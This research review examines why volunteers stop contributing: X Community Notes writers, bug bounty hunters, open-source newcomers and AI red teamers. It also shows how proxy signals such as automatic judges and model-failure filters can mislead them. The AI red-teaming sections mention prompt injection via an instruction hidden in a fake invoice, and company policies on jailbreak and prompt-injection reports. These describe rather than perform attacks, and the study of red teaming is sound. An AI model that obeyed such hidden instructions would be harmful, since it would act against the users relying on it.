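The share of notes rated helpful fell over roughly the same period, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The two declines could be connected, but they could also have separate causes. Japan seems to support a connection. The average number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025 while the worldwide total shrank, and Japanese writers are far more likely than others to have their notes rated helpful. But Japanese users also differ from the rest in what they post and argue about, which might explain the growth instead.

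### First notes on either side of the threshold

A fair test of whether writers leave because their notes are not shown needs two groups of equally good writers, only one of which had a note shown. Comparing all published writers with all unpublished ones would not answer the question, because careful, committed people write better notes and would probably stay longer anyway.

In what economists call a regression discontinuity design, the researcher plots an outcome against a score and looks for a sudden jump at the cutoff. Suppose a college gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores 70 or more on an exam. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are about equally able, so if many more of those who scored 71 go on to graduate, the scholarship is the most likely reason.

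Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues applied this method to first-time note writers, using a score of 0.40 as the threshold and measuring whether each writer went on to write a second note. Of the 105,375 first notes in their data, about 10,000 scored within 0.065 of the threshold, the range their software chose for the comparison.

About 69% of writers whose first note finished just below the threshold for publication wrote another. Publication raised this share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, to about 79%. The 95% interval for the increase runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so the data fit a small discouraging effect, no effect, or a large encouraging one.

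With an interval this wide, the study would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 19 points or larger. It could easily miss a useful effect of five or ten points. In their discussion, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues write that publication of a first note "is not a significant factor" in whether people contribute again. The data don't support a claim that strong, and the description in their abstract, "unclear", is fairer.

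The design would also have limited what we could learn from a clearer result. A first note that finishes at 0.38 is normally still at "Needs More Ratings", so the comparison is between writers whose first note was shown and writers who mostly received no verdict. It does not show whether a quick rejection would have been better than silence, or whether a verdict after two hours keeps more people than one after two days. It also provides little evidence about people whose first notes scored near zero.

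### From "5%" to "unclear"

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported that publishing a writer's first note made them about 5% more likely to write a second. Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator that this was "not a huge effect" but appeared to confirm that publication encourages writers. Later work has repeated the finding, sometimes in a stronger form. In November 2026, the month the paper was revised, Laprevotte wrote that writers whose first note reached "helpful" status were "far more likely to contribute again".

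The original analysis assumed that notes scoring above 0.40 had been published and notes scoring below it had not. But the scores in the data are final scores. A note may reach 0.42, appear on X for a day, and then fall to 0.36 as more ratings come in. The original analysis would have counted that note as unpublished, even though its author saw it published.

For the revision, the researchers checked whether each note had ever been published. Just under half of the notes with final scores between 0.35 and 0.38 had been, compared with over 90% of those between 0.40 and 0.42. Crossing the threshold therefore makes publication much more likely but does not guarantee it, and notes below the threshold are sometimes published too.

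The revised analysis corrects for this by dividing the jump at the threshold in the share of people who write again by the jump in the share who were ever published. Suppose the first jump is 5 percentage points and the second is 50. Publication status changed for only half of the group, so publication must raise the share who write again by about 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points. The correction increases the uncertainty by the same factor.

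The researchers also left out notes scoring within 0.01 of the 0.40 threshold. X keeps showing a published note if its score drops to as low as 0.39, so many notes just under 0.40 had already reached the threshold.

As a check, they looked for jumps at scores where nothing happens. These runs leave out the correction for publication history:

| Score tested | Change in the share writing a second note | 95% interval |
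|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −2.0 points | −5.7 to +2.2 |
| 0.35 | −1.9 points | −7.4 to +2.3 |
| 0.40, the real threshold | +5.0 points | −0.4 to +10.3 |
| 0.45 | +3.2 points | −5.4 to +13.8 |

The largest jump is at the real threshold, as expected if publication matters. It is close to the first version's estimate of 5%, but the revision shows that the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. An even simpler calculation gave 3.3 points, which is also too uncertain to rule out zero.

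A remaining weakness is that publication may affect which side of the threshold a note ends on, because a published note reaches many more people and their ratings can push its final score up or down. A scholarship, by contrast, can't change the exam mark it was based on. The researchers could have avoided this problem by recalculating every note's score as it stood at the time, but they did not have the computing power.

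Even if the 9.6-point effect is real, it would explain very little of the decline in retention. The share of newcomers writing a second note within four months fell by 13 points. The share of notes rated helpful fell by about 5 points between March 2024 and May 2025. If first notes followed the same trend, 5 fewer newcomers in every 100 had their first note published, which would lower retention by 0.05 × 9.6, or about half a point. Even an effect of 23.5 points, the top of the interval, would lower it by only a little over one point.

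This calculation covers only what happens after a first note. People may keep writing after one note is not shown but give up after the sixth, or they may stop after the first because they have heard that hardly any notes are published. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues leave open the longer-term effect and what keeps people writing when none of their notes appear.

### When X showed no notes at all

Community Notes broke down in May 2025, and X briefly showed no notes to anyone. The number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues.

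The drop suggests that visibility matters a lot. More than two fifths of the usual contributors were missing, a far bigger change than the threshold study shows on any plausible reading. But more than half carried on when no reader could see their notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues give more weight to those who carried on, and conclude that seeing notes published cannot be contributors' only motivation, at least in the short term.

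Both readings assume that people knew what was happening. Someone who expects to wait hours for a verdict on a note might not notice an outage, so some of the 57% may have carried on without knowing about it. Some of the missing 43% may have found the program pointless without readers. Others may have had no reminder, since seeing a note under a post is one of the things that prompts people to rate or write one. Whatever broke the display may also have made it harder to submit notes.

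A contributor who stays away only during an outage hasn't left. To learn about retention, researchers would have to check whether the absent contributors came back afterwards, and whether those who had noticed the outage were less likely to return.

### Other reasons to write

People may write notes to correct their political opponents. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Allen, Martel and Rand, conducted when the program was still a small pilot, which found that contributors tended to act against the other side. Under X's formula, few of the notes these writers most want to write will be published, because those are the notes their opponents are least likely to approve. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues suggest that such writers may take their efforts elsewhere.

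Writers whose notes are not shown may also stay. Other contributors can read a proposed note even if the public can't, and that small audience may be enough for someone who enjoys arguing with opponents.

Mantzarlis got a different answer from a few of the most active writers. Most said they wrote notes to make the internet a slightly better place. But these writers had stayed, so their answers are weak evidence of why others left.

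Writers who care about accuracy above all may choose posts that are hard to check, and their notes may be shown less often as a result, because raters also have to follow the evidence. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) found that the posts hardest to fact-check got a published note 5.0% of the time, against 9.3% for the easiest. The difference held after adjusting for the popularity of the post and its author. If writers notice this pattern, those who continue have a reason to move to easier posts.

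The threshold study measures an average effect across all of these people. Publication could matter greatly to one group and hardly at all to another, and the average would still be modest, as it is in the data. X's codes hide the writers' identities, so the researchers could not ask them how much publication mattered.

### AI writers

AI programs wrote a small part of the published notes in 2025 and about half by the middle of 2026. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review counted eight AI accounts that wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that X's own AI writer alone produced 52% of helpful notes that June.

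In R Street's data, raters also judged a larger share of AI notes helpful, 18.0% against 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict, the shares were 88.8% and 68.5%.

The comparison between AI and human writers is a little unfair because X lets AI programs write only on posts that they classify as misleading. About 18% of human notes say that a post is *not* misleading, and there is less reason to show these. But even if X published none of them, it would have published only about 11% of the remaining human notes. Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, and its notes did better than the human average even after allowing for differences in how many ratings notes received. In R Street's data, the most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need one.

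AI programs that write notes quickly and successfully could discourage human writers. The programs cannot rate notes, so Mantzarlis expected them to lengthen the queue for ratings and leave even more human notes unpublished. R Street's figures through March 2026 showed little sign of this. AI notes needed about 304 ratings for each success, compared with 908 for human notes, so the programs used raters' time more efficiently. Human writers continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. R Street concluded that AI was adding to human work without replacing it.

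But that was early in the use of AI programs to write notes. In March 2026 they wrote 12.7% of all proposed notes, and three months later X's own program alone wrote 41%.

Miller and colleagues, who work for the company that runs X, also describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if AI wrote 52% of these notes, people wrote at most 48%, which is about 0.89 times the earlier daily total (0.48 × 1.86). By this estimate, people were getting at least a tenth fewer notes published per day than before AI writers arrived. The estimate is rough because it combines the AI share from June with the growth up to September.

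A drop in published human notes doesn't necessarily mean that writers have left. Some may be writing as much as before but having fewer notes published. Others may find that a post already has a note. When X's AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the AI writer was first 60% of the time. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need for another. It could equally mean that nobody else had looked at the post, or that people who used to write such notes had stopped bothering. Another 30% of posts with a helpful note had only human notes, so people still cover some posts that AI writers don't.

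Since February 2026, X's chatbot Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" that contributors improve through ratings and written suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Suggesting an edit takes less effort than writing a note, so it may keep some people involved who would otherwise have left. A count of note authors could easily leave them out.

### Grok as a substitute

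Grok may also have drawn people away from Community Notes before AI programs wrote any notes. Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. The answer arrives within seconds, and nobody else has to agree with it first.

In a working paper that Indicator describes, Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok's arrival in early March to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it assumes the earlier trend would have continued. The program also had other troubles that spring, including a May outage that reduced participation for reasons unrelated to Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand noticed a similar fall in proposed notes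 and suggested that chatbots may be a substitute for Community Notes, but they made no causal claim.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, take the opposite view and call Grok an early complement to Community Notes. They base this on 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025. Only 17.8% of the requests asked Grok to verify something, and few of the posts involved also attracted a community note. A request to Grok did not predict whether anyone would later try to correct the post.

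The two findings are compatible because Bobek and colleagues compared posts, while Zhou and Hou counted participation across the whole program. A person who used to write a note every week might now ask Grok instead, while somebody else still writes notes on the posts she would have chosen.

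## Why do bug hunters and AI red teamers stop?

Most of the evidence on why bug hunters stop comes from asking them, because bug bounty platforms publish much less data than X, whose Community Notes data shows which writers come back. Hunters cite slow, missing and disputed replies far more often than low pay. The few studies of hunters' behavior neither confirm nor contradict this. Researchers have documented distress among AI red teamers but have not counted how many leave.

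### What hunters say would make them leave

In *The Hackers' Viewpoint*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues describe a smaller survey that preceded the survey of 159 hunters. Between May and December 2019, they asked 56 hunters to list every issue that could make them stop working on a particular program, and asked separately what made bug hunting difficult. The later survey merged reasons for leaving a program with general complaints about bug hunting, and the 159 hunters rated how challenging they found each item on the merged list.

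| Problem | Could make them leave a program (of 56) | Makes bug hunting difficult (of 56) | Weight in the survey of 159 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow replies or none | 30 | 16 | 0.130 |
| Disputed verdict, or a reward below what the rules promised | 26 | 9 | 0.120 |
| Managers who are hard to work with | 23 | 9 | 0.044 |
| Boredom, or a more interesting program elsewhere | 8 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Bugs too hard to find | 5 | 7 | 0.064 |
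| A fair but unsatisfying reward | 5 | 1 | Not rated |
| Too many duplicates | 4 | 8 | 0.078 |
| Unclear scope (which systems and flaws count) | 0 | 6 | 0.082 |

The weights come from a statistical model of which problems hunters rated above which others. The chance that a hunter rates one problem above another is the first problem's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The chance that a hunter rates slow replies above disputed verdicts is 52% (0.130 ÷ 0.250), which is close to a tie. The chance is 61% for slow replies over unclear scope and about 63% for slow replies over duplicates.

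Merging the lists hid the fact that the difficulties hunters report most often are not always the ones that make them consider leaving. Six of the 56 said unclear scope made the work difficult, but nobody named it as a reason to leave. Three did say they might leave a program whose scope was too small. Hunters also cited duplicates more often as a difficulty than as a reason to leave. But nearly twice as many said they might leave over slow replies as listed them as a difficulty.

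Only five hunters said they might leave over a fair but unsatisfying reward. Money still matters to hunters, since 42 of the 56 named it as a benefit of bug hunting and 36 considered the reward when choosing a program. Hunters can usually see what a program pays before they start, so those put off by low pay probably never join and aren't counted among those who leave. Rewards lower than the rules led hunters to expect fall under a separate reason for leaving, the second most common.

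These answers describe what could make someone stop, which may differ from what actually made people stop. They also concern one program at a time, and a hunter who leaves a company that doesn't reply for its competitor is still hunting bugs. The researchers recruited through social media, mailing lists and hunters' chat channels, so this survey too probably missed most people who had quit bug hunting altogether.

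### After a bad reply

Akgul and colleagues also interviewed 24 hunters, 17 of whom talked about responsiveness, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. Five cared about the time to payment, while others mentioned the first reply, the severity rating or the fix. Four wanted updates when a payment was late, and one of them called delays "acceptable, as long as they are giving updates". Each interview covered only some topics, so these counts do not show how common a view is.

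Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a program's assessment of a bug, and five suspected companies of cheating. One described companies asking for more information, fixing the bug, lowering its severity and then going quiet. An overloaded team may also go quiet after fixing a bug, so a hunter has no good way to tell cheating from overload.

Some hunters ask the platform to mediate with the company. Eight interviewees viewed this negatively and five positively. The platform generally can't overrule the company, and four hunters thought the platform favoured the companies that pay it. One hunter said he got a reply every two weeks because that was how often he could send a reminder.

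A company could also lose reports from hunters who still look active. Two hunters said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about scope. Another said exploiting bugs became more attractive after frustrating dealings with a program.

A bad reply can also put off other hunters who read it in a published bug report. Ten interviewees said published reports helped them evaluate programs, and three used them to judge the quality of triage. Hunters seem to forgive a duplicate ruling more easily if the company shows its evidence. Four hunters said that being added to the original report reassured them that the managers were not lying, even when they weren't paid.

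In one of the plainest accounts of someone stopping, the cause was a company's automatic firewall, not feedback. The firewall kept blocking a hunter's tests, "so I stopped doing research at their website".

HackerOne and Bugcrowd survey hunters, but they also sell bounty programs to companies and recruit hunters to work on them. They have an interest in telling customers that hunters care little about money, so their figures on motives need confirmation from other sources. HackerOne's 2019 survey found that only 14.3% of hunters took part mainly for money, while about 28% gave altruistic reasons. Walshe's *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes* suggests that the altruism figure may be too high because people like to look good. The independent survey of 159 hunters ranked money first among the benefits and altruism third from last.

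### What the records show

Walshe also studied hunters' behavior. In early 2021, he collected the submission histories of 6,813 people who had each made at least one valid report on Bugcrowd. Hunters don't announce that they are leaving, so he inferred it from how long they had been silent. He estimated from the gaps between repeat hunters' reports that 95% of next reports came within 289 days, and counted anyone who had been silent for longer as having left.

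By this rule, about 38% had left. The true share is probably higher, because no one with an account less than 289 days old could count as having left. But some of the 38% may only have moved to HackerOne, and a few will have come back after a long break.

The least productive hunters commonly submitted a burst of reports soon after joining, then stopped. Everyone in the data had at least one valid report, so rejection alone can't explain why they stopped. Walshe concludes that long-term participation "is not viable for most hackers". Some probably stopped for that reason, but others may have wanted to try bug hunting once or taken a job.

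Only 19 of the 100 hunters with the most reports had left. Each of the 100 had more than 193 valid reports, which few people could manage without staying for a long time. The low figure therefore partly reflects how Walshe chose the group and does not show that success makes people stay.

He did not test whether hunters with slow replies were more likely to leave. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) came closer, using HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020. Ng worked for HackerOne, so the researchers could use data that outsiders could not get, but Ng also had a stake in the result. They modelled how many valid reports a program received each month, using its average time to fix a bug, its bounties, its age and other features.

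Popularity can itself cause delays, because a program that receives many reports falls behind on fixes. In the simplest version of the model, slower programs received slightly more valid reports. Sridhar and Ng therefore predicted each program's fix time from its fix time three months earlier, since this month's reports can't have caused a delay back then. They also compared each program with itself over time to remove lasting differences between companies.

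In this version, each extra day of fix time was associated with 0.035 fewer valid reports a month, with a standard error of 0.03. Thirty extra days would mean about one fewer report a month, when the median program received four. But the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.8 fewer reports to 0.7 more, so the data are consistent with either a serious loss of reports or no loss. When the model also controlled for whether a program was public or private, the estimate became slightly positive.

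Sridhar and Ng measured how long companies took to fix a bug, but a program can reply within an hour and still take three months to fix it. They also counted reports rather than returning hunters, so even a precise estimate would not have shown whether slow feedback makes hunters stop.

Slow fixes may cost hunters money. Until the company repairs a flaw, other hunters can find it again and go unpaid for the duplicate report. Sridhar and Ng included fix time in their model for this reason, and six of the hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues blamed duplicates on slow patching. Hunters might leave a slow program because they waste more work there, even if they don't mind waiting for an answer.

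The effect of a program's age was much clearer. A program received about 1.5 fewer valid reports a month than it had a year earlier, which Sridhar and Ng attribute to hunters finding the easy bugs first. Doubling the average bounty was associated with only about half a report more per month, but the study could not adjust for bug severity, so it probably understates how much hunters respond to money.

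### Why fast programs might keep hunters anyway

If a study found that hunters return more often to programs that reply quickly, something other than speed could explain it. A company that can afford plenty of triage staff can probably also afford larger bounties, and it may release more new software for hunters to attack. The age of the program could also matter. A new program tends to have a short queue and many undiscovered bugs. As it ages, replies may slow down while bugs become harder to find, and hunters could leave just because there are fewer easy bugs.

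Differences between hunters create the same problem. A program might get half its reports from veterans, who write clearly, get an answer within a day and return 80% of the time. The other half might come from beginners, whose reports take ten days to check and who return 30% of the time. Retention would then be 80% after fast replies and 30% after slow ones, even if reply speed had no effect on whether hunters came back.

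Programs may also treat known hunters better. Nine interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that a hunter without a reputation is not taken seriously. If companies answer their best hunters first, fast replies will go to the people who were most likely to stay anyway. Comparing hunters who got fast replies with those who waited would then exaggerate how much speed improves retention.

### Newcomers to open-source projects

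Volunteers who write code for open-source projects face a similar wait. A newcomer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) cites earlier studies that linked the speed of the maintainer's first response to the newcomer's likelihood of contributing again.

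The paper's analysis covers a shorter period. When maintainers responded sooner, contributors tended to answer sooner. This suggests that a quick response helps keep a conversation going, but a contributor who replies the same day may still never send another pull request.

*Does the First Response Matter for Future Contributions?* (2021) sets out a plan to test whether characteristics of the first comment a newcomer receives correlate with their later contributions. The comment's content could matter as much as its timing, since a hostile reply within an hour may do more damage than a friendly one after a week.

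Both approaches test for correlations, which are hard to interpret because some changes are easier to review than others. A maintainer can check a spelling correction in a minute, while a redesign may wait for weeks, and people who submit spelling corrections may differ from people who submit redesigns in how likely they are to return.

The comparison with open-source contributors applies only partly to bug hunters. A reviewer can tell a new contributor what to change, and the contributor can often turn a first refusal into an accepted contribution, but a hunter whose bug isn't real has nothing to improve. Open-source contributors may also come back because they use the software themselves, a reason that a hunter looking for bounties doesn't have. The research makes it plausible that early replies help beginners stay, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in bug bounties.

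### The strain of attacking AI models

Some AI red teamers have a reason to stop that few bug hunters share. To test whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse, a red teamer has to repeatedly write to it as a racist would, then read and record its replies. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that taking part in this way can harm people differently from reading disturbing material produced by others.

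Pendse and colleagues base their argument largely on other occupations. Some actors have carried their characters' symptoms or thoughts into daily life. US veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had not, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence the veterans had seen. Pendse and colleagues link such effects to guilt and shame about one's own actions.

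Pendse and colleagues suggest that mistreating a chatbot can distress red teamers even though they know it can't be hurt. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. Participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when she communicated only through text, which is closer to much AI red teaming.

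Pendse and colleagues also connect strain with missing feedback. Content moderators, who review harmful posts for online platforms, rarely see what their work achieves. Confidentiality agreements can leave red teamers in the same position, and there are always more possible harms to find. They recommend debriefing sessions, varied assignments and training that presents the work as protecting people. Telling red teamers what their attacks changed, when the developer knows, might help more.

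*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also compares red teamers with moderators. It notes that the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder include repeated exposure to traumatic material at work, and that moderators have used this criterion in lawsuits against their employers.

There is less direct evidence from red teamers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. Workers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and the better they were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red teamer preferred prompts from a prepared list because he could tell himself he had not come up with them.

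Longer exposure was correlated with worse sleep, at 0.36 for hours per week and 0.43 for hours without a break. Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep (0.43² ≈ 0.18). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours.

The survey covered only people employed to do this work, so it excluded volunteers and anyone who had already quit. People who found the work unbearable may have quit before the survey, in which case the results would understate how hard the work is. Volunteers can also quit without losing a salary.

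In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured distress in 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities before and after a red-teaming session. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as inferior to those from the prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce this stereotype.

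Distress rose by 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a normal distribution, about six in seven participants felt worse afterwards. Participants also thought less of their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem did not fall significantly. Five had reactions serious enough that the researchers recommended further support.

Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short and were disappointed that they could not continue. Only one asked to stop early, ten minutes before the end. Many felt that they were protecting others from biased AI. They also judged their own attacks, so they knew at once whether one had worked, and most improved noticeably after their first success. People can evidently be distressed and still want to continue, so it is unsafe to predict who will quit from a distress score.

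The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have come from the effort the task required. The researchers had also excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma. The task lasted forty-five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of doing this for months.

The risk depends heavily on the task. An entrant who hides an instruction in a fake invoice to fool an AI agent doesn't see the kind of material that a tester of child-safety filters sees, so these studies may have little relevance to many security contests.

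### Reports to AI companies

Outside a contest, a red teamer first has to find somebody who will accept her report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Most makers of data-science platforms had none, compared with only 8% of companies that build AI models.

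Having an address to write to doesn't mean that a company wants the report. Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and what they accepted varied greatly:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that redirect a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
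| Jailbreak (a way round a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Other companies objected that they could not reproduce such behaviour consistently or fix it directly. These reasons are understandable, but excluding jailbreaks rules out much of what an ordinary user is most likely to find. Someone who reports one may get a quick and final refusal, so faster triage would not help. Some companies take such reports through a separate channel, as Google does for abuse of its products.

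Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI flaws give a timeline for replies, while only 31% of the other policies make any commitment about response times. The commitments range from "within 90 days" to a promise to answer as soon as possible. The researchers read the policies but did not time the replies, so their figures don't measure how often companies keep these promises. Their data also end in August 2025, before Google and Apple limited how many reports they would accept.

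They do cite one case in which academic researchers told several makers of commercial language software about an attack that inserted invisible characters into text. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Academics can still get credit by publishing a finding that a company ignores, but a volunteer with no paper to write has less to show for the effort. We can't infer from this one case how many volunteers give up.

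### Which causes have the best evidence?

The best-supported reason hunters stop working on a program is that easy bugs become scarce. Years of platform records show that programs receive fewer valid reports as they age, and some hunters say they leave when bugs become too hard to find or a more interesting program appears. The records don't show whether hunters left or kept looking and found nothing, but few people will search for long without being paid.

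Slow, missing and disputed replies rank next among the reasons hunters stop. Hunters named them most often as reasons for leaving, followed closely by difficult managers. They don't rank first because this evidence is self-reported, and the one relevant test of behaviour, which measured the time to a fix, was too imprecise to be conclusive. Disputes deserve nearly as much attention as delays, because a hunter who gets a faster reply may still leave if she considers it unfair.

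The evidence that low pay, duplicates and unclear scope make hunters stop is weaker. All three affect where hunters choose to work or how much they enjoy it, but few say they would leave over them. Low pay may matter more than the surveys suggest if it stops people from joining.

There is good evidence that some tasks distress AI red teamers, but almost none on whether distress makes them quit. The evidence that unanswered reports make them quit is even weaker, consisting of company policies and a single case.

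## What do contributors learn when the first signal they get is only a proxy?

Contributors waiting for a verdict still get some earlier response to their work, such as an automatic judge accepting an attack, an AI model failing a question they wrote, or a payment for finishing a batch. These early signals are often proxies, meaning easily observed measures that stand in for the result the organiser wants. People tend to repeat whatever brought a reward soonest, so if the proxy arrives in seconds and the verdict takes a month, contributors will probably learn to satisfy the proxy.

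### How a quick check can teach the wrong tactic

Suppose a red teamer has two tactics and tries each of them 100 times:

| | Tactic X | Tactic Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tries that pass the automatic check | 60 | 30 |
| Valid findings | 10 | 25 |

If she sees only the automatic check, X looks twice as good as Y, so she settles on X. At ten tries a day, with the first verdict a month away, she makes 300 tries before anyone corrects her. She ends up with 30 valid findings, when Y would have given her 75.

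X also makes more work for the organiser. If every valid finding passes the check, somebody has to read six passing attempts for each valid finding from X, but only 1.2 for each from Y. A misleading check therefore lengthens the queue and delays the verdict that would have steered the contributor away from X.

A quick verdict on a small sample could reverse her choice. Say the organiser picks six passing attempts at random from each tactic and judges those twelve first. On average, one of the six from X is valid, and five of the six from Y. She can multiply these shares by the pass rates she already knows:

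- X: 0.60 × 1/6 = 0.10 valid findings per try
- Y: 0.30 × 5/6 = 0.25 valid findings per try

With only twelve verdicts, luck can still mislead her. Because X passes the check twice as often, Y looks better only if its sample contains more than twice as many valid findings as X's. That happens about 88% of the time. The two tactics tie 6% of the time, and X looks better in the other 6%.

An inaccurate check doesn't harm her choice as long as it ranks the tactics in the same order as the verdict. If Y had passed 70 times instead of 30, she would have picked it from the start, even with nearly two thirds of its passing attempts invalid. An organiser who measures only how often the check is right can miss whether it ranks the tactics correctly.

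There is some experimental evidence that rewards redirect effort. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who expected a reward made slightly worse drawings than the others, and drew less in their free time once the reward had gone. Santy and colleagues argue that paid data platforms similarly lead workers to care about finishing quickly. But the experimenters varied whether the children expected a reward, not when they received it, so the result supports only part of the mechanism. The organisers of the projects below did not randomly vary the timing either. Their records show fairly well what kind of work gets past a proxy, but much less about what people learned from it.

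### Questions that stump AI models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, collected the questions from outside experts. Writers entered a question and its answer, and several leading AI models then tried to solve it. The question went to human reviewers only if the models failed (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Writers made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them, or 19%, reached the reviewers. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

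The models' failure was a proxy for difficulty. A question can pass this test because it is hard, or because the writer's answer is wrong and a model's correct answer is counted as a failure. One computer science question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The writer asked what the acceptance rate would be if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", because the two jobs use different computing routines, whose results differ very slightly. The correct answer is exactly 1, so any model that gave it lost the mark.

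Selecting questions that models fail can raise the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong official answer, and the models are marked wrong on 15% of the sound questions and 95% of the flawed ones. Then about 143 sound questions and 48 flawed ones pass. The overall pass rate is 19%, as in the real project, and a quarter of the questions that pass have wrong answers, up from 5% of the drafts. In this example, the filter alone causes the increase, without the writers learning anything.

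Writers may also have learned to stump the models with vague questions. When the models solve a question, its writer can revise it until they fail, and making it vaguer will often work as well as making it deeper. Comparing the error rates in each writer's early and late submissions, using the record of 70,000 attempts, could settle whether this happened.

The human reviewers were supposed to catch bad questions, but they did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question at the edge of a research field. Their approval was therefore also a proxy to some extent.

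### How many answers were wrong?

The organisers offered a bounty for reporting errors until 21 March 2025. They removed the errors that people had correctly flagged, along with questions that a web search could easily answer, and set the final exam at 2,500 questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025).

Outsiders continued to find errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI tools to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*) and released a smaller, vetted set. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), researchers who needed physics questions with several steps of reasoning closely reviewed 99 and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect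 or physically impossible.

The largest audit came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question and AI models solve each one several times as a cross-check. Where the experts found a fault they could fix, two teams separately proposed a correction and a third group of experts chose the final version.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
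|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Public set | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16 wrong or unphysical |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 corrected, 689 unresolved |

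Many of the corrections changed only the writer's explanation, which nobody uses to score a model, so the 1,143 in the last row is not a count of wrong answers. About half of the questions that failed the first check still had a fully valid answer, and the rest were wrong or too hard to verify.

In their reply, Phan and colleagues argue that a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. A single reviewer can be mistaken, and some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience that a literature search won't confirm. Other questions ask for the best of the listed options, while some critics looked for an answer that was true without qualification. They have also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep correcting.

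The reply explains part of the gap between 18% and 29%, but roughly one question in six is still in dispute by the organisers' own count. That is a lot for an exam whose writers had money and credit at stake. We can't tell from this how many of the errors came from the filter, because expert questions are hard to write and some would have been wrong anyway.

Zhai and colleagues provide better evidence about the filter. They compared AI models' scores before and after correcting the wording or answers of faulty questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 originally got 33% on the whole exam but only 14% on the faulty questions. After the corrections, it got 43% on the whole exam and 52% on those same questions. For all seven models in the comparison, the faulty questions seemed harder than average until they were corrected, when they turned out to be easier than average.

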